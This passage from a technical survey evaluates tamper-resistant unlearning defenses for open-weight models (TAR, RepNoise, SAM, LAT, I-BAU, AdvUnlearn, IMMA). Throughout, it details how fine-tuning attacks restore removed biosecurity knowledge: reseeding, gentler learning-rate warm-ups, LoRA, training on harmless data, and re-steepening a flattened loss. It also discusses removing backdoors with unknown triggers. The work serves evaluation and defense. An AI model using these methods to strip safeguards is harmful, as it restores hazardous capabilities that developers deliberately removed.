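Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google tested how well TAR holds up when the attacker departs from the simulation. The group included Peter Henderson, who had led the work on MLAC. They downloaded the biosecurity models that Tamirisa and colleagues had released and attacked them with fine-tuning, first changing only the random seed and then making larger changes. The ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered about 71% of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly, and the TAR model about 28%, so an attack that raises the TAR model's score above 60% has removed most of the protection.

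### The same attacks with other seeds

The first three attacks came from the TAR paper. Each trained all the weights on the forget set for 1,000 steps, with an optimizer and learning rate that the simulation had also used. They differed from one another only in batch size and in whether the learning rate had a short warm-up. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two failed completely and the third brought accuracy up to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with TAR's own code, shuffling the examples differently each time. The best run of each attack brought accuracy above 60%.

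The published scores all fell within the range of the five new runs, so the original measurements were not wrong, but each came from a single run, and scores vary widely between runs. Retrying an attack takes little fine-tuning compared with building the defense. Five runs of 1,000 steps total about a tenth of the roughly 48,000 simulated attack steps in TAR's training.

The attack that had reached 45% was nearly identical to one of the simulated attacks. It used the same data, optimizer, learning rate, schedule and batch size, and differed only in its length and the order of its examples. The simulated attack stopped after 64 batches of 64 examples, or 4,096 of the 6,046 available. The test attack went through all of them more than ten times. TAR's outer loop had therefore never included an attack that finished even one pass through this dataset.

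In an MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) found the same kind of inconsistency. Zhang attacked TAR both by training all the weights and with methods that save compute by training only a few parameters. The same attack succeeded under some initializations and failed under others. TAR still resisted tampering better than models without safeguards, but Zhang considers the variation a critical security risk because one successful run is enough to produce a model that people can misuse.

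### Other software and a gentler start

Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with the standard fine-tuning tool from Hugging Face, whose open-source software many developers use. They kept the same nominal settings, but the attacks became more stable and generally more successful. They did not identify which difference between the two programs was responsible. A real attacker would probably choose the standard tool, so tests that use only a defender's own training code can overstate the protection.

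Qi and colleagues then changed the learning-rate schedule of one of the three original attacks. That attack had used a short warm-up followed by a constant rate, and its results varied so much between runs that it sometimes failed. With a longer warm-up and a rate that decayed afterwards, it recovered most of the lost accuracy in every run, whichever software they used. They estimated that the new version needed no more computing than the original.

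They had chosen this schedule after looking at why some attacks failed. When they fine-tuned the TAR model with the original settings, the attacker's loss jumped in the first few steps, where the gradients were extremely large. They suspect these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights, which broke the model before it could relearn anything. With the gentler start, most of the jump disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

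The one-weight defense described earlier behaves in a similar way. With curvature $h=25$, an attacker who starts at a learning rate of 0.1 diverges immediately. Suppose the attacker instead raises the rate evenly from zero to 0.1 over 100 steps. Step $t$ then multiplies the weight by $1-0.025t$, and after 13 steps the weight is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{13}(1-0.025\,t)\approx 0.075.$$

This is below the success threshold of 0.1, and the learning rate has reached only 0.013. The attacker's learning rate is rising toward the value that the defender simulated, but the attack succeeds long before it gets there.

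The real attacks used AdamW, for which the explanation needs a small adjustment. In plain gradient descent, a gradient a thousand times larger produces a step a thousand times larger. AdamW divides by a running estimate of the gradient's size, and leaving aside a small shrinkage of the weights, its update is

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $m$ is a running average of recent gradients, $v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step the fraction is very close to $+1$ or $-1$ for almost every weight, so each weight moves by about $\eta$ however large the gradient is. A step of this normal size can still overshoot badly if the loss is steep enough. A warm-up reduces $\eta$ at the start, so it should help with either optimizer.

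Tamirisa and colleagues' own measurements also fit this explanation. In one of their 1,000-step attacks, the model's predictions stayed close to maximum entropy for about the first 200 steps, and the attacker's loss never fell below 7. The outer loop had trained the model to do this by rewarding high entropy after an attack. But all six simulated attackers began at their full learning rate, so the defender could do well in training by making a full-sized first step ruinous, and the simulation never tested the effect of a smaller one.

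The learning-rate tests by Rosati and colleagues, described earlier, are also consistent with this explanation. The rate that broke TAR was a quarter of the lowest rate in the simulation. The attack at an even lower rate failed, perhaps because its steps were too small to make much progress. The explanation is well supported but unproven. Qi and colleagues changed the warm-up and the decay together, so their experiment does not show how much each contributed.

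### LoRA and harmless data

Every simulated attacker in TAR trained all the weights. One attack in the TAR paper used LoRA instead, but its other listed settings matched those of the attack that had reached 45%. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that the LoRA attack largely broke the safeguard, and Qi and colleagues confirmed the result. But only two of the 28 attacks in the published average used LoRA. Qi and colleagues argue that if an attacker may use LoRA, a successful LoRA attack is a failure of the defense.

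LoRA may succeed partly because it also changes the model slowly at first. One of its two added matrices usually starts at zero, so their product is zero and the first few steps barely affect the model's behavior. Nobody in these studies tested that explanation. LoRA also restricts the directions in which the weights can move, and this alone could take the attacker away from the region where the outer loop had made training hard.

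Another attack used no hazardous text. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on the retain set alone, with the gentler schedule, and recovered much of its accuracy on the biosecurity questions. They argue that if a model has really lost some knowledge, training on data without that knowledge should not bring it back. In their view, TAR had left the knowledge in the model and only made it hard to use.

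However, the retain set was somewhat related to the questions. It came from a collection of biology-related text, which Tamirisa and colleagues had divided by asking a language model which passages concerned cellular biology. Some useful material may have ended up in the harmless part. But that does not easily explain why, with some settings and seeds, training on the same text also restored the model's accuracy on WMDP's chemistry and cybersecurity questions. Biology text can hardly teach cybersecurity, so that knowledge must already have been in the model.

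Harmless training does not always have this effect. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on economics texts, its biosecurity accuracy rose by only two points. This run used a different subject from the retain-set attack and a learning rate ten times lower, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

### Hidden knowledge and damaged abilities

The knowledge was accessible without any fine-tuning in the first TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released. WMDP scores normally come from comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. The first release scored 24.0% on this measure, slightly below chance. Adding the invisible marker that normally opens a text raised its score to 39.8%. It scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the answers.

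Tamirisa and colleagues trained the second release on cleaned data. It no longer had this weakness and scored between 24% and 28% in all four prompt formats that Qi and colleagues compared. Prompting lies outside TAR's threat model, but the earlier weakness shows that a low score before an attack can result from the question format, which makes it a poor baseline for judging how much an attacker has recovered.

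Both releases had also lost far more general ability than the designers' tests had shown. Tamirisa and colleagues had used MMLU, which only requires the model to pick a letter. Qi and colleagues added tests that require written answers. The table gives their results, in percent, before any tampering.

| | Ordinary Llama-3-8B | TAR, first release | TAR, second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
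| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The model could still choose the right answer to multiple-choice questions fairly often, but its written answers were often incoherent. In an arithmetic problem about selling duck eggs, its answer turned into fragments of words, code and foreign scripts after the first few words. It also became more willing to comply with harmful requests in general. Qi and colleagues suggest that the additional training made it forget some of its earlier refusal training.

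The TAR models also answered harmless biology questions less fluently. Qi and colleagues asked 100 such questions, including "What is microbiology?", and measured fluency by the answers' perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable. The answers averaged 3.8 for the ordinary Llama model, 5.0 for the first TAR release and 16.4 for the second. Adding the opening marker raised the second release's average to 91.6. The retraining that closed the prompting loophole had made the model much worse at ordinary biology.

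TAR lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 11 points, but these wider tests showed more serious losses. The defended model could no longer do several kinds of everyday work, which would leave most users little reason to choose it over an unprotected one.

### The designers' reply

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted the finding about random seeds and explained why their own tests had missed the variation. They were training on several processors at once, and the library that divided the data among them replaced their seed with a default. Because of this fault, mentioned earlier, the test attacks had only repeated data orders from the simulation. Qi and colleagues had noticed the same fault while preparing their tests and avoided it by shuffling the data before passing it to the library.

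The apparently new test attacks therefore presented the examples in the same order as in training.

After correcting the fault, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated one 1,000-step attack five times, with a different order each time. In all five runs, the attacker's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps, then diverged depending on the order. They then retested their main models with 500-step attacks, averaging three seeds for each, and narrowed their claims. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning. They changed this to "hundreds of steps" in the published abstract.

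| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed resistance | thousands of steps | hundreds of steps |
| Length of test attacks | 1,000 steps, some 5,000 | 500 steps |
| Number of biosecurity attacks | 28 | 26 |
| TAR, biosecurity accuracy after attacks | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| RMU, biosecurity accuracy after attacks | 57.7% | 64.9% |

The rise from 31.3% to 35.2% can't be read as the effect of the seed fault, because Tamirisa and colleagues had also retrained TAR on cleaned data and changed the set of attacks. The score for RMU, which doesn't simulate an attacker, rose even more, so the new tests were probably harder on average despite being shorter. In the chemical and cybersecurity models, TAR's average after attacks hardly changed.

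The reply answers part of the criticism. The seed tests by Qi and colleagues ran for 1,000 steps, twice as long as the revised tests, so they do not contradict the narrower claim. The defense appears to resist attacks like the simulated ones for 500 steps. But the claim still depends on the attacker's settings. One attack by Rosati and colleagues succeeded after about 126 steps, well within the revised budget.

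### A defense with no simulated attacker

Qi and colleagues also tested RepNoise, or representation noising, which Rosati and other colleagues had published in 2024. RepNoise has no inner loop. It trains the model once, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{retain}}-\alpha L_{\text{forget}}+\beta L_{\text{noise}}.$$

The first term preserves performance on ordinary text, and the second raises the prediction error on harmful answers. The third, $L_{\text{noise}}$, measures how far the model's internal activations on harmful text are from random noise. The positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of the last two terms. The aim is to remove the information that an attacker's fine-tuning would rely on. RepNoise's designers had reported that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples.

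In the original tests, the examples always came in the same order and the model always chose its most probable next token, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores under those conditions. They then shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates in the original study, the most harmful of the five models scored almost the same as a model with no defense. With the standard Hugging Face tool, the attacks worked more consistently, and RepNoise gave no visible protection.

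RepNoise has no inner loop to overfit to, but it still failed on reseeding, so this kind of fragility is not limited to bilevel training. A single fixed test can make any defense look stronger than it is, and designers who adjust a method until it passes that test may overfit the method to it by hand.

Faults in the original code probably added to the false impression. The attacker's training loss included the questions and the padding (filler that makes all examples the same length) as well as the harmful answers, so some of the training did not help the attack. Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used to train the defense and carry out the attack. When they repeated the evaluation with the standard tool and separate sets of questions, they found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

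RepNoise also had not removed the harmful information. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 examples, none containing a harmful request, it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. This happened with two different sets of such examples and took no more computing than the larger of the original attacks. RepNoise is closer to a weak defense than to an overfitted one, because it failed against the ordinary attack it was meant to stop once they carried out that attack properly.

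### Overfitting or protection that ran out

TAR's failures are harder to classify. It resisted the specific attackers it was trained against, so a large drop in protection elsewhere could be overfitting. Because of the data-order fault, the first tests used only familiar orders, and new orders led to successful attacks. The protection probably wore off at some point after 500 steps that varied from run to run, and the fault had kept the designers from seeing that variation. Overfitting to the familiar orders is less likely, because a defense that depended on recognizing particular sequences of examples should have failed early, and the new orders made little difference at 500 steps.

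Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each version for 1,000 steps. The longer the simulated attack, the longer the protection lasted and the higher the real attacker's loss plateaued. Each version resisted for more steps than it had been trained against, but training against 64 steps did not reliably protect the model for all 1,000.

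They also compared TAR models trained with and without one type of simulated attacker, which starts on harmless text and switches to biology partway through. Test attacks that mixed the two kinds of text brought biosecurity accuracy to 58.7% in the model trained without this attacker, but only 29.7% in the model trained with it. Including the attacker also lowered the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. These results are direct evidence that TAR's protection depends on which attackers the defender simulates. They are also evidence that the protection can spread to related attacks, because the test attackers trained on the two kinds of text in the opposite order and for nearly eight times as long.

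Whether TAR overfitted therefore depends partly on which threat model it was meant to cover. The original threat model allowed attacks of 1,000 to 5,000 steps, so it permitted a longer run with a new seed, which was enough to defeat TAR. Under the revised threat model, a new seed alone does not defeat it. Both threat models permit LoRA and lower learning rates, and attacks that use them show that TAR works much better against attackers who, like the simulated ones, train all the weights and start at the full learning rate.

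## Unlearning trained against simulated recovery of the knowledge

TAR simulates the attacker's fine-tuning step by step, which takes a long time. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. TAR took 7,442 minutes to train, more than five days, while a method with no simulated attacker took 15 minutes. Most other developers of unlearning defenses have chosen a faster inner loop, which pushes the weights, the internal activations or the prompt a short way in the most damaging direction. The outer loop then trains the model to keep the knowledge suppressed despite this push. A short push is very different from real fine-tuning, so these defenses protect against relearning only if resistance to the push carries over to fine-tuning.

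### Knowledge that returns from unrelated text

Unlearning methods without an inner loop usually minimize

$$\ell_f(\theta;D_f)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta;D_r),$$

where $\ell_f$ suppresses the forget set $D_f$ and $\ell_r$ preserves performance on the retain set $D_r$. RMU, described earlier, is one of them. Another is NPO (negative preference optimization), which treats the forget set as a list of answers that the model should avoid. Neither method prepares the model for what its users may do to it later.

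Even harmless fine-tuning can undo much of the unlearning. Wang and colleagues took unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight language model, and fine-tuned them on six everyday tasks, including school mathematics, sorting news by topic and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They measured accuracy on the WMDP biology questions at three points in each run and averaged the results. RMU had lowered accuracy from 64% to 32%, but accuracy averaged 58% during fine-tuning. NPO had lowered it only to 48%, and it averaged 53% during fine-tuning.

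In another test, the researchers used NPO to make a model forget BBC news articles. Its score for reciting the articles word for word fell from 58.4 to 2.5, but returned to 57.3 after they fine-tuned it on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The puzzles did not contain the articles, so the text must have survived in the weights.

Earlier studies had also recovered unlearned knowledge. According to Wang and colleagues, Łucki and colleagues (2024) restored most of the unlearned information with ten unrelated examples, and Hu and colleagues (2024) did so with a small amount of data related to the forget set. When the data is related, the attack might be teaching the model the information again rather than recovering it. Deeb and Roger (2024) addressed this by training the model on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on others that could not be inferred from them. The attack recovered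 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, successfully attacked every unlearning method they tested and found fine-tuning especially effective.

### A short push to the weights

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, represent relearning as a small shift $\delta$ in the weights. The inner loop picks the most damaging shift of length $\rho$ or less:

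$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

This is the form of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique that researchers first developed to help models perform well on new data. The inner problem needs no search. Over a short distance the loss is nearly a straight slope, so the worst shift goes directly uphill. With $g$ for the gradient of the forget loss, it is $\delta^*=\rho\,g/\lVert g\rVert$, and substituting it gives

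$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta^*)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert g\rVert.$$

The outer loop therefore suppresses the knowledge and also flattens the forget loss around the released weights. Booster relies on a similar effect.

Fan and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.01. A value of 0.001 gave little protection, and 0.1 interfered with the unlearning. They then attacked Zephyr-7B by fine-tuning it on a few examples from the forget set, and averaged the results over five trials. The table shows percent accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. In the middle row, the inner loop samples random shifts instead of using the worst-case one.

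| | Before attack | 20 examples, one epoch | 40 examples, one epoch | 60 examples, one epoch | 20 examples, three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with random shifts | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| NPO with SAM | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 41 |

SAM helped in every case, and it helped clearly more than random shifts did when the attacker went over the same 20 examples three times. Its advantage over plain NPO shrank from 13 points to 8 as the number of different examples grew from 20 to 60. The unlearning itself lowered general knowledge. The model scored 42% on general knowledge with SAM and 44% with plain NPO, while Wang and colleagues measured about 58% for the original Zephyr.

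SAM also protected against some attacks that the inner loop had not simulated. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 60 examples of news, mathematics or film reviews, and each time the models trained with SAM answered fewer hazardous questions correctly than those trained with NPO alone. SAM also resisted optimized jailbreak prompts that restored much of what NPO alone had suppressed. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies SAM to models that handle both images and text, also to resist relearning.

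All these attacks were short, but even a short attack may move the weights much farther than the simulated one. If an AdamW step changes each of $d$ weights by the learning rate $\eta$, it moves the model a distance of $\eta\sqrt d$. With 8 billion weights and $\eta=5\times10^{-6}$, that is about 0.45, or 45 times the simulated distance. Many weights move less than this, especially during a warm-up, but an attack lasting dozens of steps will soon leave the region that the inner loop explored. Outside that region, SAM can help only if the loss happens to stay flat over a much larger area than the training required.

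The measured benefit also depends heavily on how researchers tune the method. In Fan and colleagues' test with 60 examples, accuracy rose from 26% to 55% despite SAM. Wang and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Fan's, ran an attack of the same size on another Zephyr model trained with NPO and SAM, and accuracy rose only from 44% to 46%. But their model had forgotten much less before the attack, so it is not as much safer as the smaller rise suggests.

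### Preparing for harmless fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues' own method, invariant unlearning (ILU), simulates no attack steps. It adds a penalty to the ordinary unlearning loss $\ell_u$:

$$\min_\theta\;\ell_u(\theta)+\lambda\,\Big\lVert\nabla_{w}\,\ell(w\circ\theta;D)\big|_{w=1}\Big\rVert_2^2.$$

$D$ is a dataset for some ordinary task, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier on the model's output, fixed at 1. The penalty is small when a slight change to $w$ would barely change the loss on $D$. Wang and colleagues use the penalty to approximate a model that has already converged on the task, so that fine-tuning changes the model less.

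The defender still has to choose $D$, and the defense could overfit to it. Wang and colleagues used only school mathematics problems as $D$, then fine-tuned the model on each of the six everyday tasks. Average accuracy on the hazardous questions was 58% with RMU alone and 35% with the penalty. With the penalty, it was 36% after fine-tuning on mathematics and between 33% and 38% for the other five tasks, so the defense worked about as well on new tasks as on the one used to train it. Using three datasets instead of one did not improve the results further.

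The methods were less resistant to training on hazardous data. After one epoch on 60 examples from the forget set, accuracy rose from 32% to 64% with RMU alone, from 32% to 46% with ILU, and from 34% to 40% with SAM. Wang and colleagues attribute SAM's advantage to its designers' prior knowledge of the attack, since SAM directly opposes recovery of the forget set. ILU is designed for users with harmless aims, and it works better in that setting than against an attacker who has the forgotten material.

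### One relearning attack on many defenses

Rosati and colleagues ran larger relearning attacks on ten earlier defenses. They fine-tuned all the weights of 8-billion-parameter Llama models on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and measured accuracy on 255 others. Each run lasted up to 510 steps, or three passes through the questions in batches of six. The learning rate rose over the first tenth of the run and then declined. They stopped a run early if accuracy passed 60% or the model broke down, and averaged the results over three seeds.

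The table gives the average number of steps before a run stopped. If the attack had not succeeded after 510 steps, a percentage shows the final accuracy. GradDiff is a simple unlearning method that raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.

| | Accuracy before attack | $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $8\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
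| No unlearning | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 44.4% | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

The 60% threshold is higher than the original model's accuracy of 48.2%, so an attacker has to do more than restore the lost knowledge to reach it. At the lowest learning rate, RMU and NPO both stayed below the threshold for 510 steps, but by then their accuracy had risen above the original model's. SAM's accuracy ended slightly below the original model's, and only TAR's stayed close to where it started.

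At higher rates, SAM made almost no difference. The gap between 73 and 66 steps is smaller than the variation between seeds, about 11 steps for each method. At $8\times10^{-6}$ the two averages are equal. At $3\times10^{-5}$ SAM lasted longer, but the results for plain NPO varied by 25 steps. By contrast, SAM clearly helped in Fan and colleagues' tests against attacks with 20 to 60 examples. By step 66 of this attack, the model had trained on nearly 400 questions.

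That pattern suggests overfitting, since the defense helps against attacks close to the simulated one but hardly at all against those farther away. The evidence is indirect because Fan and colleagues attacked Zephyr with passages from the forget set, while Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama with exam questions. A fairer test would run small and large attacks on the same two models, with and without SAM. RMU and plain NPO have no simulated attacker to overfit to. They are weak against relearning, lasting only 30 and 40 steps at $10^{-5}$, compared with 20 for a model with no unlearning.

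TAR did better, taking at least three times as long to break as the undefended model at every learning rate, and more than five times as long at the lowest.

The attack at $3\times10^{-5}$ broke TAR even though its learning rate lies between the two used in the original simulation, $2\times10^{-5}$ and $4\times10^{-5}$. It also succeeded after about as many steps as the simulated attacks lasted, so the higher learning rate suggested by the table can't be the only explanation. Unlike the simulation, the attack used a 51-step warm-up, much smaller batches, and questions instead of biology text. The warm-up is a likely cause, given what Qi and colleagues found with a gentler start, but no one has tested these differences separately.

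Rosati and colleagues took the defended models from public collections, so the TAR model may have been trained against a simulation with other settings. Even so, the case for overfitting in this table is strongest for TAR, because its designers showed that it resists attacks like the simulated ones for hundreds of steps.

GradDiff's mean of 223 steps at $5\times10^{-6}$ is mostly due to one lucky run. The reported mean and spread imply that this run lasted all 510 steps, while the other two ended after about 80. A researcher who ran only that seed would have concluded that this simple method beats TAR.

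Rosati and colleagues also attacked flatness directly. They made the strongest directions in the weight matrices of 20 layers ten times larger and added layers to cancel the effect on the model's output. This made the loss surface steeper. At the learning rate they used, NPO with SAM had previously lasted 510 steps before passing 60%. It now lasted about 70, compared with 73 for plain NPO. If SAM protects a model by flattening the loss, an attacker who holds the weights can apparently make it steep again.

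Although TAR overfit to its simulated attacker, it also resisted some optimizers outside the simulation. An attack with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of an update across directions, raised the undefended model's accuracy past 60% in about 190 steps. Against TAR, the same attack left accuracy at 29% and broke some of the models. But an attack with Sophia, an optimizer that estimates the curvature of the loss, succeeded against TAR in 86 steps.

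### Perturbing activations

In latent adversarial training (LAT), the inner loop perturbs the model's internal activations, and the outer loop adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite the perturbation. Let $f$ be the part of the model that turns an input $x_i$ into activations and $h$ the part that turns those activations into an output. With $y_i$ for the desired output, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, solve

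$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\;L\big(h(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The perturbation is meant to imitate the effects of inputs that no one has thought of yet. A real attacker isn't expected to change the activations directly. Activations represent concepts more compactly than raw text or pixels do, so a small change to them might trigger a failure that would be hard to find by searching through inputs.

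LAT is meant for unforeseen attacks, so Casper and colleagues tested it on attacks they had kept out of training. They used 18 types of image distortion and eight trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs the input, across many trade-offs between accuracy and robustness. On one overall measure, LAT's improvement was 68% greater than ordinary adversarial training's, both for the image distortions and for trojans triggered by a patch on the image. It was only 1.5% greater for trojans triggered by natural features, and the advantage was about 1% in a text-classification task.

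Ordinary adversarial training sometimes made Casper and colleagues' image classifiers less robust to the held-out distortions than they had been before it. In most runs, this was true of most of the versions saved during training. As in the one-weight example, preparing for one attacker had made the model more vulnerable to others.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give the inner loop a more specific goal. It looks for the perturbation that best produces an unwanted output $\tilde y_i$:

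$$\delta_i^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;L\big(h(f(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big).$$

In unlearning, $\tilde y_i$ is the forgotten text. The outer loop then trains the model to suppress that text even with the perturbation in place.

To test relearning, Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model for 20 steps on the same two examples from the forget set and recorded the best of its scores at steps 5, 10 and 20. Zephyr originally answered 62.5% of the biology questions correctly. After the attack, the model trained with RMU alone scored 50.3%, and the one trained with RMU and LAT scored 43.0%. With a version of gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the forget set's text less likely, the scores were 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it.

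Across the biology and cybersecurity questions, the attack, using only two examples, closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models without LAT, and 59.9% with it. This is some evidence that resistance to changed activations carries over to changed weights. The effect is modest, and for RMU on biology, the seven-point difference is no larger than the standard error of one of the two scores.

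Wang and colleagues found an even smaller benefit from LAT when they fine-tuned Llama models on the six everyday tasks. Average accuracy on the hazardous questions was 39% for plain NPO and 36% for NPO with LAT. TAR and ILU both kept it at 30%, and the original model scored 71%. We can't tell from these results whether LAT overfits, because neither group reported how well its unlearned models resist the simulated perturbations. If the models resist them well, the poor results after fine-tuning are a failure to generalize, but otherwise LAT may just be a weak defense for this purpose.

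### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

Removing a trojan, or *backdoor*, is a harder kind of unlearning, because the defender usually doesn't know which trigger to train against. I-BAU, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021), has the inner loop invent one. For a classifier $f_\theta$ and $n$ clean images, it solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

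The simulated trigger is a single pattern $\delta$ that the inner loop adds to every image. It can have any shape and appear anywhere, but its overall strength cannot exceed $C$. The outer loop trains the classifier to label images correctly despite the pattern. The outer loop also calculates how the worst pattern changes as the weights change, which the first-order shortcut ignores.

Zeng and colleagues say that I-BAU assumes nothing about the attack strategy or trigger pattern. They report that it was the only defense in their comparison to work against all eleven backdoor attacks they tried. It needed as few as 100 clean images and took about seven seconds in the standard case of one trigger and one target label. This is good evidence that the defense works for triggers of different shapes. However, the formula still assumes that the trigger is a single added pattern that falls within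 a bound. A trigger that bends the picture or takes a different form in each image doesn't fit that description, and a very strong trigger might exceed the bound.

The evidence that LAT removes backdoors from language models is mixed. Sheshadri and colleagues used it on five models without knowing the triggers, and it worked much better than ordinary preference training in all five. But Casper and colleagues found that, with some settings, both LAT and training on perturbed inputs made a language model more responsive to its trojan.

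### Image generators and hostile prompts

Developers of image generators use unlearning to remove a concept, such as nudity or an artist's style. A user can try to bring it back with an unusual prompt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, simulate that user. Their method, AdvUnlearn, solves

$$\min_\theta\;\ell_u(\theta,c^*)\quad\text{where}\quad c^*=\arg\min_{\lVert c'-c_e\rVert_0\le\epsilon}\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,c').$$

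Here $c_e$ is a prompt for the forbidden concept, and the inner loop may change up to $\epsilon$ of its tokens. The attack loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is low when the unlearned model, given the altered prompt $c'$, behaves as the original model did with $c_e$. The outer loop then unlearns the prompt $c^*$ that the attack found.

Zhang and colleagues first added this loop to ESD, a standard method that steers image generation away from a concept. When the concept was nudity, the loop cut the success rate of hostile prompts from 73% to 43%. But image quality suffered badly, with a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones rising from 18.2 for plain ESD to 26.5 with the loop. The original model scored 16.7.

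They reduced this side effect by adding a training term that preserves the model's response to ordinary prompts. They also trained the text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers, instead of the network that produces the image. A developer can plug the resulting encoder into other image generators, but with an open-weight model, a user should be able to swap the ordinary encoder back in just as easily.

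The attack in AdvUnlearn's main robustness test also alters prompts, so it is close to the simulated one. Fine-tuning the model is a different kind of attack, and AdvUnlearn's threat model does not include it. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, report that image generators can relearn a concept through fine-tuning even after unlearning designed to resist hostile prompts. Their comparison includes RECE, which repeatedly searches for new ways to express the concept and erases them. It does not include AdvUnlearn, so the result suggests a weakness in AdvUnlearn without demonstrating it.

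### Simulated relearning in image generators

Gao and colleagues put fine-tuning into the inner loop. Their method starts with an unlearned model and, in each round, trains a copy for one or more steps on part of the forget set. The outer loop then changes the original weights to make this attack less productive and more destructive. With $\theta'$ for the attacked weights, $L_F$ for the loss on the attacker's images and $L_R$ for the loss on images to retain, it minimizes

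$$-L_F(\theta')-\zeta\,\big[L_R(\theta')-L_R(\theta)\big].$$

The first term keeps the forbidden images hard to learn. The second rewards damage to related harmless concepts, so that a model relearning nudity, for example, would lose its ability to draw skin. For a single small step of size $\tau$, the objective is approximately

$$-L_F(\theta)+\tau\,\lVert\nabla L_F(\theta)\rVert^2+\tau\zeta\,\nabla L_F(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_R(\theta).$$

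The middle term shrinks the gradient the attacker follows, as in Booster. The last term makes the harmful and harmless gradients oppose each other, which SEAM later did for language models. Both effects hold at the released weights, but as with SEAM, the formula doesn't ensure that they persist through a long attack.

Gao and colleagues report that the method slows relearning. They added some variation to their tests by taking the attacker's images from a different generator than the one used for the simulation. Their copyright and style attacks lasted 100 steps.

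Zheng and Yeh's *IMMA* (2023) takes a similar approach. Its inner problem adapts the model to a forbidden concept, and its outer problem looks for starting weights that make this adaptation work poorly. Rosati and colleagues independently tested IMMA on Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, after using ESD to remove nudity. They followed IMMA's procedure, using 50 images for the defense and another 50 for a LoRA attack. They counted the instances of nudity that a detector found in 205 generated images.

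| | Instances of nudity |
|---|---|
| Original model | 346 |
| After ESD, before attack | 59 |
| After ESD and attack | 311 |
| After ESD, IMMA and attack | 128 |

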